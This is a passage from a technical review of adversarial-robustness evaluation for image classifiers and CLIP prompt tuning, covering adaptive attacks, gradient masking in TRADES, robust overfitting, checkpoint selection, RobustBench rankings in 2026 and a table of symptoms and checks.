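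Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients at every step when attacking randomised defences, because a single gradient reflects only one random draw. One defence's accuracy under attack was 26.3% in this test, down from the reported 52.8%. CLBP averages over random variants of each image, so it needs this kind of test.

*MeanSparse* (2024) tests its method with an adaptive attack. The method modifies an already trained network by adding a component that removes small variations of internal features around their averages. The attack adds a penalty that steers the perturbation away from changes the component would remove. This attack was stronger than ordinary 50-step PGD, but the component still improved robustness against it.

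### APT under different attacks and prompts

An adaptive attack on APT computes the perturbation through the trained prompt. This matters because AdvPT lost nearly all of its protection once the attacker knew the prompt. Li and colleagues attacked APT this way throughout and argue that their test is therefore already adaptive. They seem right, because the prompt is the only thing APT adds to the model.

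They also tried several attacks at 4/255 on prompts trained with all the data:

| Prompt | Clean | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | KL-based attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 32.98% | 10.34% | 10.02% | 8.55% | 23.34% |
| APT, shared context | 54.95% | 24.76% | 22.17% | 19.69% | 39.40% |
| APT, per-class context | 59.43% | 27.05% | 24.69% | 22.47% | 42.80% |

With the shared context, AutoAttack eliminated about a fifth of the accuracy that remained under PGD. APT's lead over hand-written prompts shrank from 14.4 to 11.1 points. The AutoAttack averages use only 5,000 ImageNet images to save computation, so the two tests don't cover exactly the same images.

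The KL-based attack that TRADES uses in training is a poor test on its own, because it doesn't use the label and can even change a wrong prediction to the correct one. The shared-context model misclassifies 45% of clean images, so the score can be noticeably inflated unless the test counts these images as failures from the start.

The attacker's choice of text affected accuracy more than the choice between PGD and AutoAttack. When Li and colleagues computed the PGD perturbations with the trained prompt, the shared-context model classified 24.76% of images correctly. Its accuracy was between 35.26% and 35.78% when they used four hand-written texts instead, 37.92% with random letters, and 36.58% with random numbers. For the per-class context, accuracy was 27.05% with the trained prompt and 42.09% with "a photo of a".

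Mismatched text had raised the score of hand-written prompts by at most about three points. Training moves the prompt further from ordinary wording, which probably explains why the mismatch matters more here. The experiment is also evidence that APT's robustness is real. If the gradients through the trained prompt were misleading, attacks through other prompts would probably have done better, but they all did worse.

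### False robustness in TRADES

TRADES training can produce a model that resists PGD but is much less robust than its PGD accuracy suggests. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* describes two runs that differed only in their random seed. Both trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, a β of 3, a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 0.1.

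| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Unstable | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

Someone who compared only clean and PGD accuracy would choose the unstable model, although AutoAttack shows that it is about half as robust.

To see how often this happens, the researchers repeated the training with new seeds. They counted a run as unstable if its accuracy under PGD was at least eight points higher than under Square Attack. The table shows the number of unstable runs out of ten:

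| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the learning rate to 0.01 at a batch size of 128 removed the problem at β = 3 but not at β = 1. Instability was much rarer on CIFAR-10, with one unstable run in six at β = 1 and none at β = 3 or 6. All these runs used a constant learning rate. When the rate dropped in stages, as is more usual, all three runs at β = 1 were still unstable, averaging 28.80% accuracy under PGD and 4.82% under AutoAttack. The three runs at β = 3 and the three at β = 6 were stable.

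The usual β of 6 is therefore fairly safe, while low values need more care. These rates may not apply to CLIP, because the experiments trained small networks from scratch and the effect of β depends on the temperature.

The proposed cause is gradient masking, in which the loss surface becomes so rugged that its gradient no longer leads to harmful perturbations. Square Attack can still find these perturbations because it doesn't use gradients. The researchers measured the masking with the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which DAC-LoRA also uses to decide when to stop its attack. A high FOSC at the end of an attack means PGD hasn't converged.

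In one unstable run, the FOSC rose sharply at epoch 102. The gradient of the KL term spiked in the same epoch, while the gradient of the clean term stayed fairly steady. Accuracy on perturbed training images also jumped and at times exceeded accuracy on clean ones, which means the perturbations were making the images easier to classify. The researchers conclude that the network had overfitted to the TRADES attack. This fits the measurements but does not explain why the problem is most common when β, the weight on the KL term, is small.

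Some runs recovered by themselves after an unusually large update, which suggested a remedy. The program computes the FOSC on validation images after every epoch. If it exceeds a threshold, the program adds Gaussian noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch and doesn't save the current model as the best checkpoint. On the seeds that had been unstable, this remedy raised average AutoAttack accuracy from 12.92% to 19.99%, about the same as for regular runs, and lowered clean accuracy from 54.24% to 52.90%. A larger β, a larger batch size or a lower learning rate is simpler to try first. In any case, the final test should include Square Attack.

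### Robust overfitting and the choice of checkpoint

A model can also lose real robustness if it trains for too long. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that adversarial training keeps lowering the robust loss on training images long after robust accuracy on test images has peaked. They compared the best checkpoint with the average of the last five epochs, using PGD:

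| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

On CIFAR-10, the peak came shortly after epoch 100, when the learning rate first dropped. Lowering the rate more smoothly didn't prevent the decline and gave a lower peak.

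TRADES also loses robust accuracy when training runs too long. In a rerun by Rice and colleagues, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% at the best checkpoint to 49.4% at the end. With the same architecture and attack, standard adversarial training reached 57.7% at its best checkpoint, slightly more than the best published TRADES result of 56.6%. The model used to represent standard adversarial training in the original TRADES comparison had probably trained for too long.

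Early stopping worked better than most other remedies for overfitting. A ResNet-18 scored 53.1% with early stopping, whereas at the end of training it scored 44.8% with weight decay, 50.9% with mixup (which blends pairs of training images) and 51.2% with cutout (which hides part of each image). Only combining early stopping with extra unlabelled images did clearly better, at 59.8%.

Choosing the best checkpoint by its score on the test images leaks information about them. Rice and colleagues instead held out 1,000 of CIFAR-10's training images, tested checkpoints on attacked versions of these images during training, and kept the one that did best. It scored 53.1% on the test images, compared with 53.3% for the checkpoint with the best test score. With 1,000 images, the standard error of a score near 53% is about 1.6 points, so small differences between epochs mean little.

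When a prompt is trained on 16 images per class, there may be too few to hold any out for validation. Li and colleagues set the number of epochs in advance and report the last checkpoint, which avoids using test data but can't detect overfitting. With TRADES, selecting a checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on a validation set is also risky, because it favours checkpoints with masked gradients. It is safer to run Square Attack on the validation images before accepting a checkpoint, and to leave the test images unused until every choice is final.

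### Where RobustBench stands in 2026

In May 2026, the most robust CIFAR-10 model in the tables of Croce and colleagues was a WideResNet-94-16 that Bartoldson and colleagues published in 2024. Its accuracy was 93.68% on clean images and 73.71% under attack at 8/255. MeanSparse was second with 73.10% under attack, and the original TRADES model was 64th. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also ranks the WideResNet-94-16 first.

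On ImageNet at 4/255, the leader was MIMIR, a large Swin transformer, with 78.62% clean and 59.68% robust accuracy. Another Swin transformer of the same size had 59.56% robust accuracy, a difference of six images out of the 5,000 ImageNet images that RobustBench uses.

Bunzel ranks MeanSparse first on both datasets, with accuracies of 75.28% and 62.12%. RobustBench lists it at 73.10% and 58.92%, which puts it first in neither table. The results probably differ because Bunzel uses AutoAttack scores, while RobustBench shows the lowest accuracy under any known attack, including adaptive ones. Bunzel also notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024.

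The tables give each model's architecture but not its training loss, so we can't tell from the ranking which loss is best. MeanSparse is added to a trained model and is not a loss. The ninth and tenth CIFAR-10 entries are more comparable because they share an architecture. The ninth uses Cui and colleagues' decoupled KL penalty. The tenth, which scores less than half a point lower, matches the baseline with the ordinary KL penalty in Cui and colleagues' experiments.

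### Symptoms, causes and checks

| Symptom | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy keeps falling as PGD gets more steps | The attack hasn't converged | Run APGD and add steps until the score levels off |
| Cross-entropy attacks find far fewer errors than margin attacks | Vanishing gradients, often from very large logits | Rescale the logits or use the DLR loss |
| Square Attack finds more errors than PGD | Gradient masking | Run all of AutoAttack, then an adaptive attack |
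| Accuracy on perturbed training images exceeds accuracy on clean ones | The model has overfitted to the training attack | Measure the FOSC and test with a different attack |
| PGD accuracy on training images drops to zero within an epoch or two | Catastrophic overfitting in one-step training | Run PGD on a training batch after every epoch |
| Robust accuracy on held-out images declines while training loss falls | Robust overfitting | Compare earlier checkpoints on the held-out images |
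| A tuned prompt looks robust to attacks built with "a photo of a" | The attack uses the wrong text | Attack through the trained prompt |
| Predictions for the same image vary between runs | Randomness in the defence | Average the gradient over many draws at each step |
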